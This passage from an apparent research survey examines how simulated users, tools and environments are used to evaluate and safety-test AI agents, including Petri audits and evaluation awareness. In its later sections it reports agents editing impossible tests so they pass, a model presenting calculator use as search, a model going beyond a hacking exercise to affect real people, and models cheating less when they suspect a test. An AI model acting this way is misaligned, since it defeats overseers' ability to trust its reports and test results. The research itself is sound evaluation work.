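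Each task ran only once per customer model. Chance could produce a spread of up to about 6 points among seven such averages, so most of the 15-point range is probably real. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score as the agent differed by nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet playing the customer.

An agent can also get the same score on tests of different difficulty. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, the agent scored 94.7 per cent with each of two customer models, though one model followed its instructions fully in 74 per cent of runs and the other in only 47 per cent. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the success rate, but successful agents made about one fewer tool call, so their task was easier.

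The choice of model mattered little, however, in *AppWorld-UL* (2026). Its main score had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points when different models simulated the user, and a manual check found 4 incorrect replies out of 312. The simulated user answers the agent's questions from information that the benchmark supplies, which probably leaves little room for models to answer differently. If so, testers can make results depend less on the simulator by specifying more of the information it uses.

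Rankings can change if a simulator treats one agent differently from the others, and the usual quality checks can miss this. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced such a bias by telling a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work. This shifted the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the sets of quality measures taken from three earlier studies detected the bias.

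### Splitting the variation

With several agents and several simulators, a tester can divide each score into parts:

```
score = overall average + agent effect + simulator effect + interaction
```

The agent effect is how much better or worse than average an agent does across all simulators. The simulator effect is how much a simulator raises or lowers every agent's score. The interaction is whatever difference remains, such as when one agent does especially badly with a particular simulator.

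Without GPT-5.2 as a simulator, the overall average score is 65.7. Kimi K2.5's effect as the agent is −7.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus's effect as the simulator is −2.3, so the expected score for this pair is 56.0. Kimi scored 52.4 with this simulator, which makes the interaction −3.6, though part of that may be chance.

A simulator effect changes the level of every score but leaves the order alone. Only an interaction can change the order. Applied to the OccuBench scores, a standard analysis of variance gives these rough estimates:

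| | All three simulators | Without GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread between agents | 6.3 points | 6.8 points |
| Typical spread between simulators | 21.1 points | 3.0 points |
| Interaction and chance | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Reliability of ranks from one simulator | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reliability of levels from one simulator | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Each spread is a standard deviation. The reliability of ranks is the agents' variance (the square of their spread) divided by the sum of that variance and the interaction variance. For the reliability of levels, the sum also includes the simulators' variance. Three simulators are far too few for a precise estimate, and one unusual model, GPT-5.2, accounts for nearly all of the 21 points. Still, including it makes the level of a score almost meaningless while barely affecting the reliability of the ranking.

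This calculation treats the tasks as fixed. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, include the tasks as well, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. They studied scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and turn its output into actions. Their formula works for simulators too:

```
reliability of ranks = V(agent) ÷ [ V(agent) + V(agent × task)/t + V(agent × simulator)/m + V(rest)/(t × m) ]
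```

Here V is a variance, t is the number of tasks and m is the number of simulators. Adding tasks reduces the second and last terms in the brackets, but the third shrinks only if the tester adds simulators. Hardy and colleagues found the equivalent limit with scaffolds. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 in their nine main benchmarks. In the least reliable benchmark, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

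Comparisons between agents are fairer when every agent is tested with the same simulator, so *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports only runs that share a simulated user. But that simulator may still suit some agents better than others, so the ranking may not hold with a different one.

A single run per task can be misleading. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, differences between repeated trials accounted for 40 to 80 per cent of the variance in scores from a judge, more than differences between scenarios did. When a model simulates the environment, that variation comes from both the agent and the simulator. To measure the simulator's share, a tester can repeat a fixed sequence of actions, as *Implicit Intelligence* did. Repeated runs won't reveal an error the simulator makes every time, such as always assuming the year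 is 2026.

No published study seems to have run the full design, with many tasks, several agents, several simulators and repeated runs of each combination. A smaller version is still useful. If every agent passes a task with one simulator and fails it with another, the specification probably omits something the task depends on. The tester can read the two sets of transcripts, find the missing date or rule, and add it to the specification.

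## Do results in a simulated environment hold in the real one?

Two simulators can agree and both be wrong. If Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus each let an agent book a room that the real hotel would refuse, the agent's two scores will match, but the real booking will still fail. To find out whether a result holds in the real environment, the tester has to decide which part of it should hold, then compare that part with what happens there.

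### Equal scores, equal ranking and the same failures

Suppose an agent attempts the same 100 tasks in a simulated hotel and in the real one. False successes raise the simulated score, while false failures, which are tasks the agent completes only in the real hotel, lower it:

```
simulated score − real score = false successes − false failures
```

Equal scores therefore require only that the errors cancel out, just as a perfect consistency ratio can hide disagreement on individual tasks.

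Ranking depends on how the errors differ between agents. If an agent's bias is its simulated score minus its real score, then for agents A and B:

```
simulated gap = real gap + (bias for A − bias for B)
```

A bias that is the same for every agent, like the simulator effect in the OccuBench scores, cancels out when agents are compared. But a simulator that adds 5 points to the stronger agent's score and 20 to the weaker agent's reverses any real lead of less than 15 points.

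| Claim | What must be true | What the tester can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | False successes and false failures balance for each agent | Estimate how many real tasks an agent will complete |
| Equal ranking | The agents' biases differ by less than the real gap between them | Choose the better agent |
| The same failures | Each task has the same outcome, for the same reason | Find and fix an agent's weaknesses |

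If every agent gets the same outcome on each task in the simulation as in the real environment, the agents' scores and ranking must match too. But a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong, and small errors in the scores can put two close agents in the wrong order. Claiming that outcomes, scores or rankings hold in the real environment also assumes that the simulated tasks resemble the real work, that the same outcomes count as success in both, and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.

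Robotics researchers have run many paired trials of this kind. *WALL-SS* (2026) tests a simulator that generates video of a robot at work, comparing 600 simulated runs with matching real ones. The simulated success rates are on average only 2.8 percentage points too high. However, 45 of the 332 runs that failed in reality succeeded in the simulation. These figures imply that about 28 runs succeeded in reality but failed in the simulation, so the outcomes differed in roughly 12 per cent of runs.

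*SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests control programs for a robot arm, found that every program did better in simulation than on the real robot, by between 9 and 31 points. Of the paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One cause was a plastic bin that weighed much less than its simulated copy, so the real arm moved it more easily. The paper concludes that comparisons between programs still hold on the real robot. That is reasonable for programs whose scores are far apart, but simulation raised some programs' scores by up to 22 points more than others', which could reverse a smaller real lead.

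A high correlation between simulated and real scores doesn't guarantee that the simulation ranks agents correctly either. Suppose three agents score 80, 75 and 40 in the real hotel, and 70, 72 and 45 in the simulated one. The correlation is 0.98, but the best agent in the simulation is only second best in the real hotel. *SimFoundry* (2026), another robotics study, therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation. For each agent, this measure takes the largest gap in real scores between it and any agent that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across agents. Here the gaps are 5, 5 and 0, so the average is 3.3 points, which is fairly small.

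Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured how often a judge prefers the worse of two similar agents. They ran 25 agents on customer-service tasks with coded tools and a simulated customer, then compared the judge's ranking of the agents with one based mainly on the final database. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' true success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge preferred the worse one 31 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for other pairs. The 31 per cent is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 12 to 50 per cent. Among the better half of the agents, 55 per cent of pairs were this close, and those are the pairs a company is most likely to be choosing between. The tools were real code, so simulating them would add the simulator's errors to the judge's.

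### Errors that raise or lower a score

A simulator that accepts invalid actions tends to raise an agent's scores by producing false successes, which Trace2Env was built to prevent. A simulator that invents constraints tends to lower scores, because the agent fails or wastes turns on a rule that doesn't exist.

The same simulator can do both. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of personal applications, compared simulated tools with the real server of Lark, a workplace platform. It used 50 recorded calls, half of which had succeeded, and gave the simulation the exact state that existed before each call. One set of simulated tools was built from the documentation alone. For the other, the researchers sent the real server many valid and invalid calls, and a model then wrote code to reproduce the server's behaviour.

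| | Documentation only | After probing the real server |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls wrongly rejected | 13 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Invalid calls wrongly accepted | 8 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The net effect of these errors depends on how often the agent makes valid calls. At the documentation-only rates, if a careful agent makes 90 valid calls out of 100, the simulator would wrongly reject about 47 of them and wrongly accept about 3 of the invalid ones. If a careless agent makes 50 valid calls out of 100, the simulator would wrongly reject about 26 and wrongly accept about 16. These errors would narrow the gap between the two agents and could reverse it.

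Knowing a simulator's typical error isn't always enough to predict whether agents will score too high or too low. Guo and colleagues had a judge rate simulated replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 5.93 on calls that the real service had accepted but 2.06 on calls that it had refused, where MirrorAPI averaged 8.28. GPT-4o probably answered many requests that it should have rejected, which ought to make tasks easier. But agents did worse with GPT-4o as the simulator than with the real services, so other faults in its replies must have outweighed any such effect.

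Simulators seem to score agents too high when the agents take actions unlike those in the simulator's training data. *WorldGym* (2025), which describes another video simulator for robots, added random noise to the actions of a control program that had supplied some of the training data. The simulator greatly overestimated how often the noisy versions succeeded, but still ranked them correctly. The simulated TextWorld also gave too high a score to GPT-4o-mini, whose actions differed from those in the simulator's training data.

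Even without bias, invented data limits what a tester can conclude from a score. As with the simulated Seattle forecast, the tester can check whether the agent followed the right procedure but not whether the figures are correct. Following the right procedure doesn't guarantee success either. In *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation*, how closely an agent's tool calls matched the expected ones correlated with success but didn't fully determine it.

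If a simulated tool returns facts about the real world, an agent may answer from its training data instead of using the tool. *Qwen-AgentWorld* avoids this by simulating search engines for fictional worlds, such as one set in 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. The agent has to search because the answers aren't in its training data.

A simulator can reproduce real services only as they appeared in its training data, unless the specification includes later changes. If a hotel has since renamed an argument of its booking tool, the simulator may accept the old call and reject the new one. An agent trained on data from the same period would then pass the simulated test but fail with the real tool, while an agent that used the new name would fail the test but succeed with the real tool. Current documentation helps, but Guo and colleagues found that some services no longer behaved as their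 documentation described.

If the agent, simulator and judge come from the same model family, they may all rely on the same outdated information, and nothing in the run will expose the error. Bodhwani and colleagues also found direct evidence of favouritism, with a judge rating agents from its own family 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale. All four judges, from two companies, still produced rankings close to the database's, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. A judge from another family therefore helps to detect favouritism, but not mistakes that every family makes.

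### Faults that clean environments leave out

A simulated environment can follow its specification perfectly and still be too easy, because real systems fail in ways the specification omits. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues collected 22 kinds of disturbance and linked each to a published study or to a fault reported by users of agent software. In one report, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent program froze. In another, a program had no time limit on its requests, so a slow reply could leave it waiting forever.

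The largest drop in accuracy, roughly 40 per cent, came from misleading information about the tools. For example, the right tool had a discouraging description, while a similar but wrong one had a name ending in `_Fast`. Environment specifications with a handful of clearly named tools don't test this. Training can help somewhat. A small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on disturbed requests and tool descriptions also recovered about 27 per cent of the accuracy gap on runtime errors, which its training had not included.

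The benchmark applies a disturbance to every sample in a test, and its runtime errors always occur on the first tool call, so these drops don't predict how much accuracy an agent will lose in real use. If a fault that lowers accuracy by 30 per cent affects one task in 20, the average loss is about 1.5 per cent. A tester needs logs from the real system to know how often each fault occurs.

### Real customers and simulated ones

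The closest comparisons with reality are between simulated customers and people, because researchers can replace one with the other and leave everything else unchanged. *Lost in Simulation* did this with retail tasks from τ-bench, where the tools are real code. The researchers first ran all 115 tasks five times each, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success rate from zero out of five to five out of five.

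People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played the customer, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant received written instructions and attempted four of the tasks by chatting with the same GPT-4o agent. The benchmark's usual program scored the results by checking the final database and the information the agent gave.

The agent succeeded in 45.2 per cent of tasks with the American participants. The comparable figure for the simulated customer is 50 per cent, which follows directly from the choice of tasks. These averages are close, so the study also compares success at each level of difficulty:

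```
calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × | success with people − success with simulated customer |
```

Here i is a difficulty level and wᵢ is the share of the human attempts at that level. The error for American participants was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the averages. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 per cent, it succeeded with people 39.0 per cent of the time.

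The gap on the hardest tasks may be partly due to how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task 30 per cent of the time has a one-in-six chance of failing five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), so some of those tasks were probably possible for the agent. This can't explain the gap at 60 per cent. The average for all 115 tasks was about 68 per cent, so repeating those runs should, if anything, have raised the simulated score, moving it further from the human score. But each level had only three tasks, so either gap could depend heavily on one unusual task.

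The results also differed between speakers of two American dialects:

| American participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The difference between dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They recruited white speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between those groups. The differences between countries were not significant. For speakers of Standard American English, the average with people almost equals the simulated 50 per cent, but the calibration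 error is nearly 12 points.

The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with the simulated customer but only 24.5 per cent of those with people. They blamed the human customer alone for 62.2 per cent of the failures with people, for example for misunderstanding the task or leaving out part of it. A developer who studied only the failures with the simulated customer would learn little about how to help confused customers.

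*Lost in Simulation* tested one agent, so it cannot show whether agents rank the same with simulated users as with people. A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also tested only one agent with people, GPT-5.2. It compared 451 people playing the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. Most general-purpose models playing the customer produced a higher rate, up to 77.8 per cent. They were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of the human ones.

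The study also raises doubts about what the real score should be. Of the conversations that the benchmark's program marked as failed, the human customers considered 70.6 per cent successful. Some of those customers may not have noticed a wrong entry in the database. But a task can also have more than one acceptable ending, and a correct refusal may satisfy a customer.

### From customers to tools

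Much of this doesn't apply to simulated tools. A person can phrase a request in many acceptable ways, whereas hotel software has a definite reply to each call. Politeness, dialect and impatience have no obvious equivalent in a booking system, so the 15-point calibration error can't be used to estimate the error for a simulated database.

The method does carry over to simulated tools. A tester can keep the agent, tasks and scoring fixed, swap the simulated tools for real ones, and compare results both on average and at each level of difficulty. Simulated tools may also share the tendency to be too helpful. A simulated customer who volunteers an order number removes a step the agent should have had to take, and a simulated tool does the same if it returns more fields than the real one or repairs a malformed request. Paired tests could show whether tool simulators do this often enough to raise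 scores.

The consistency ratios for ALFWorld and WebShop are one kind of paired test of simulated tools, but they come from games and a research copy of a shop. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's own products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an older model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then counted again in real conversations after the new model's release.

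In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the simulation was better at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common than at predicting its exact rate. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. The median forecast of the rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model did about as well overall, and the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds.

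The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on messages from its own users, which removed any difference in what people asked. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

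These forecasts covered single replies. In a harder test, the researchers took 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI staff working with a coding agent and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. Another GPT-5.4 model compared a real and a simulated ending for the same session and tried to pick the real one. It was wrong 11.6 per cent of the time at first, and 49.5 per cent, close to guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code, look up past tool calls and read from live services. With this access, rates of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.4 sessions were close to those in the real ones.

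This is the strongest evidence so far that simulated tools can preserve how an agent behaves in real work. But it comes from a simulator that had far more information than an environment specification usually contains and that ran many commands as real code. The original session is also less useful when a new agent takes a different path. The simulator and the model that tried to detect it were both GPT-5.4, so the detector might have missed errors that they share.

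A tester who can afford a few real runs can use them to correct a large number of simulated ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, describes a robotics method called SureSim that combines the two. A simple version of the idea is:

```
estimated real score = average of all simulated runs − average of (simulated − real) in the paired runs
```

Suppose an agent completes 60 per cent of tasks in the real environment, and the simulation produces false successes on 10 per cent of tasks and false failures on 5 per cent. If n tasks are run in both environments and enough others are run in simulation alone, the variance of the estimated success rate is about 0.148 ÷ n, compared with 0.24 ÷ n from the n real runs alone. Each real run then adds as much precision as about 1.6 real runs would without the simulation. If each error rate is 20 per cent,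 the variance rises to 0.40 ÷ n, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulation, even though its average score is exactly right. SureSim's tests showed the same limit, since adding more simulated outcomes did not make the estimate more precise when they correlated poorly with real ones.

### Training an agent in a simulated environment

Developers also use simulators to train agents, then test them in real or coded environments. If training in simulation improves real performance, the simulator must be accurate in some respects. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent trained on 4,000 simulated office and computer environments improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The same training produced almost no gain with a general-purpose model as the simulator, so the quality of the simulator mattered.

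WideSearch is a benchmark in which agents collect facts from the web into tables. Training an agent for 60 steps in fictional worlds raised its score from 34.0 to 50.3 per cent, while training it for 60 steps with a live search engine raised the score from 34.0 to 45.6 per cent.

But the simulated search engine was deliberately unlike a real one in that it was instructed to leave full answers out of its search results, so that the agent had to open the pages. Agents trained in simulation went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while those trained with real search dropped to 1.5, because real results often contained the answer. Leaving out answers made the simulator good for training, but it would make test scores misleading, because the simulator would penalise an agent that relied on search results even if that worked well on the real web.

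Simulation without such instructions was much less useful. On Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 applications, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 with plain simulation and rose to 36.1 with controlled simulation. The controlled simulator also had more information about the hidden state, so both realism and deliberate difficulty may have contributed to the gain.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the tasks, play the customer, simulate the tools and judge the results. After training in this environment, a previously untuned model of the same size improved on all six parts of two separately scored benchmarks and beat the other training methods on five. Its score on long tool-use tasks rose from 0 to only 7.88 per cent, but the other methods scored close to zero.

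An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be a reliable judge of how well an agent would do in a real company. It can still be a useful trainer because of how the training works. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the method compares their rewards with each other:

```
advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards
```

Training makes an attempt more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning its reward is above average. If a simulator adds the same amount to every reward, the average rises by that amount too, and the advantages don't change. The agent learns what it would have learned from an unbiased simulator, but its reported score is too high by that amount. Training can also work despite errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as long as better attempts usually get higher rewards.

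## How are simulated environments used in safety tests, and do agents notice?

A safety test checks whether an agent does harm while it works, for example by deleting a customer's records or lying about what it has done. In a simulated hotel, an agent that cancels the wrong guest's booking harms nobody, and the tester can repeat the same confusing case a hundred times.

An accident in July 2026 showed the risk of leaving part of the environment real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people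 and organisations. With a simulated internet, the testers could have observed such attempts without affecting anyone outside the test.

A tester can also create a rare situation by adding a sentence to the environment specification. For example, the agent might find evidence of fraud in a company's files or a notice that a newer model is about to replace it. In real use, an agent might work for years without encountering either.

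### ToolEmu and its two emulators

ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) is the founding work on this kind of test. Ruan and colleagues simulated the tools, so they could give agents access to email or bank accounts without building either. Each test case includes a set of tools, a user's request, and notes on what could go wrong. The requests often leave out something important, so a careless agent can do harm while trying to help.

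Suppose a hotel manager tells an agent to cancel Mr Lee's booking. ToolEmu's standard emulator responds as ordinary software probably would, so in most runs the hotel would have one Mr Lee. The adversarial emulator also uses notes on what could go wrong and creates conditions that make those problems more likely. It might add a second Mr Lee, so that an agent that cancels the first match may cancel the wrong booking. This makes failures easier to find, but the resulting failure rate doesn't show how often the agent would make this mistake in an ordinary hotel, where two guests seldom share a name.

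After each run, a judge, which ToolEmu calls the safety evaluator, decides whether the agent's actions were risky. Ruan and colleagues also had people check whether the detected failures could have happened with real tools, because an emulator can cause a failure by returning something that no real tool would. The reviewers judged most of the failures realistic. This check finds false alarms, but it can't find cases where the emulator wrongly refuses a dangerous action that real software would have carried out, because the transcript then shows no harm.

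The study's agents ran on models from 2023, so their failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the study's design is still much more useful.

### An auditor that plays the user and the tools

Anthropic released Petri, its open-source tool for automated safety tests, in October 2025. In Petri, one model, the auditor, simulates nearly everything around the agent under test. The tester writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes the situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then writes the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), invents its tools, sends the user's messages and makes up the reply to each tool call. A judge scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

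*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) includes five seeds, or instructions for the auditor, that test whether an agent is honest. In each, the auditor gives the agent a program with a real bug and a failing test that no correct program could pass. The simulated user asks the agent to fix the program without changing the test. An honest agent reports that the test is impossible, while a dishonest one edits the test so that it passes.

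The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else, which it often does when the agent refuses or says that this looks like a test. This makes the results harder to count, because a run where the agent mentions a test in the first branch but not in the second could count either way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, reports separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches.

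An auditor that looks too hard for bad behaviour can change the test. In some of Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the agent was supposed to help with harmless research, such as improving a model's mathematics. The auditor sometimes changed the task to teaching the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and agents sometimes refused. A tester who looked only at the refusal rate would wrongly conclude that the agents had refused the harmless task, which the auditor had never given them.

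Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0, which makes the auditor and the agent under test separate components, and has handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 ready-made seeds. An add-on for coding agents, which Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes, runs the agent inside the program that developers use in practice, such as Claude Code. This takes some of the writing away from the auditor:

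| | Standard Petri | Petri with Dish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The auditor writes it | The real one |
| Tool definitions | The auditor writes them | The real ones |
| User's messages | The auditor writes them | The auditor writes them |
| Replies to tool calls | The auditor writes them | The auditor writes most of them; planning and bookkeeping tools run normally |
| Details that the program adds about the computer and session | None by default | The real ones, which the auditor can rewrite |

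Dish leaves the hardest part of the simulation unchanged, because the auditor still has to keep track of what the agent's earlier actions changed.

### Clues from the simulator and clues from the scenario

Realism matters because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Souly and colleagues separate an agent's suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task.

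An agent may suspect a test because of errors in the simulation or because of the scenario itself. In a simulated hotel, for example, forty bookings might all arrive at exactly noon, or a room might be free in one reply and occupied in the next. A better simulator would remove these clues. But even if the replies are perfect, the agent may suspect a test when it finds an email in which the manager admits to stealing from guests, because few real booking jobs involve a confession. The tester can't remove that clue without removing the situation that the test is about.

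To measure the two separately, Souly and colleagues summarised the tasks from real coding sessions by AISI staff and had the auditor simulate a new session for each. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. When the same set-up simulated the sabotage scenarios instead, every model judged the simulated transcripts more test-like than the real ones. Since the simulation method hadn't changed, most of the difference probably came from the scenarios. The near-chance result comes from coding tasks and 2025 models, so it may not hold for newer models.

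Kissane and colleagues use a similar comparison to calculate a realism win rate, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the simulated transcript as the real one. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would give a rate of 50 per cent. For the five impossible-test seeds, the rate was 4.6 per cent with standard Petri and 32.8 per cent when the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

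The judge explained what made the tests recognizable. With real material, it cited an overly clean environment far less often, and unnatural users and artificial pressure less often. But it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues think this is because the richer environments are harder for the auditor to keep track of. Realistic detail can therefore worsen state drift, which can reveal that the environment is a test.

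Real material helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. In another seed, an agent learns that it will soon be shut down and replaced, and it can prevent this. The win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the seed to make the story more plausible raised the win rate to 15.0 per cent, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

Models also mistake real use for a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confidently labelled some genuine coding sessions as evaluations, and when Kissane and colleagues had it compare real transcripts with each other, it judged those with harmful requests the least realistic. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate a test if the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use. This argument works well for tests built from common tasks, but is much weaker for extreme scenarios that the agent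 may never meet outside a test.

### Screening out unrealistic moments

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a realism classifier, a model that checks what the auditor is about to send to the agent. If a message or tool reply seems implausible, the classifier sends it back to be rewritten before the agent sees it. The classifier must not flag suspicious details that the scenario needs, such as evidence of fraud in a test about fraud. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

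Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand to add background, including specific names and places, because vague seeds had left the auditor to invent details that were often unrealistic. Similarly, Chuang and colleagues found that deleting starting facts from business scenarios led their simulators to fabricate more.

Tests on ten models, with two auditors, measured how often the agents said that they suspected a test. For Claude models, the median drop in this rate was 21.7 per cent with the new seeds alone, 37.2 per cent with the classifier alone and 47.3 per cent with both. The combined drop is close to the roughly 51 per cent expected if the two methods worked independently (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so they seem to address mostly different problems. Anthropic had no concrete evidence on how much unspoken suspicion fell.

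Most kinds of misbehaviour stayed about as common as before, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, this seems to be because some agents missed the opportunities for misconduct, rather than because they behaved better. Anthropic had placed these opportunities later in the run and surrounded them with routine material to make the scenarios realistic. If 20 per cent of agents that read an incriminating email would act on it, but only half of agents open the email, the measured rate falls to 10 per cent. A tester can avoid this mistake by counting only the runs in which the agent saw the evidence.

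In the settings Meridian Labs publishes for Dish, the screening filter is off unless the tester turns it on, and its default pass mark is 0.6. Two test reports on Dish and Petri might therefore describe quite different levels of realism.

Other methods prepare the environment before the run begins. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes a system that creates the files, system prompt and tools and gives the auditor a plan to follow. This makes the environment more consistent between repetitions and is meant to make the scenarios less suspicious. Making the simulated user sound more human has worked less well. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose individual messages were hard to tell from real ones, but giving it to the auditor did not make whole audits more realistic.

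Williams and colleagues largely avoid the problem of models noticing the test by starting from real conversations. In their simulated deployments, models suspected a test about as often as in real use and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The method works only for situations that users have already brought to an earlier model, so it can't supply the rare cases that ToolEmu and Petri were built to create.

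### How often agents suspect a test

The simplest measure is how often an agent mentions a test without being asked. Across Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 per cent of cases without reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. The early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. Souly and colleagues also asked the models directly to tell sabotage tests from real use, and the early Opus 4.5 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 4.5, so a model can mention tests less often and still recognise them just as well.

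Much higher rates have appeared since. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and the scenarios differ from those in the earlier study, so the two sets of figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. But at 96 per cent, testers can no longer use the common check of setting aside runs with signs of suspicion and looking at the rest, because almost no runs are left.

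Anthropic also looks for suspicion in the model's internal activity. A judge scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness appear to be connected to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The figures all come from one method, which makes them better evidence of a rise.

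They still don't show whether suspecting a test made the agent behave better or worse, which is Cheema's main complaint. An agent that suspects a test might refuse to commit fraud it would otherwise have committed, or it might commit the fraud because it assumes nobody will be hurt. Both choices would count towards the 43 per cent.

### Does suspicion change what agents do?

To find out whether suspecting a test makes an agent more cautious, researchers need to change the test's realism, or what the agent believes about the test, and keep the rest the same. Comparing runs where the agent was suspicious with runs where it wasn't can't answer the question, because an obvious trap might cause both the suspicion and the caution.

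Kissane and colleagues did this with the impossible-test seeds. As the win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests did not change significantly. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tampered slightly more often in the more realistic versions, but with a large margin of error. This is fairly weak evidence that realism doesn't matter. With only 50 audits per version, chance could easily produce a difference of ten points, so a real effect of that size might not show up. The judge still recognised about two-thirds of the most realistic audits, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

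*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models in a single environment that tempts agents to cheat, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, the cheating rate of the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The line made little difference for Claude Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent.

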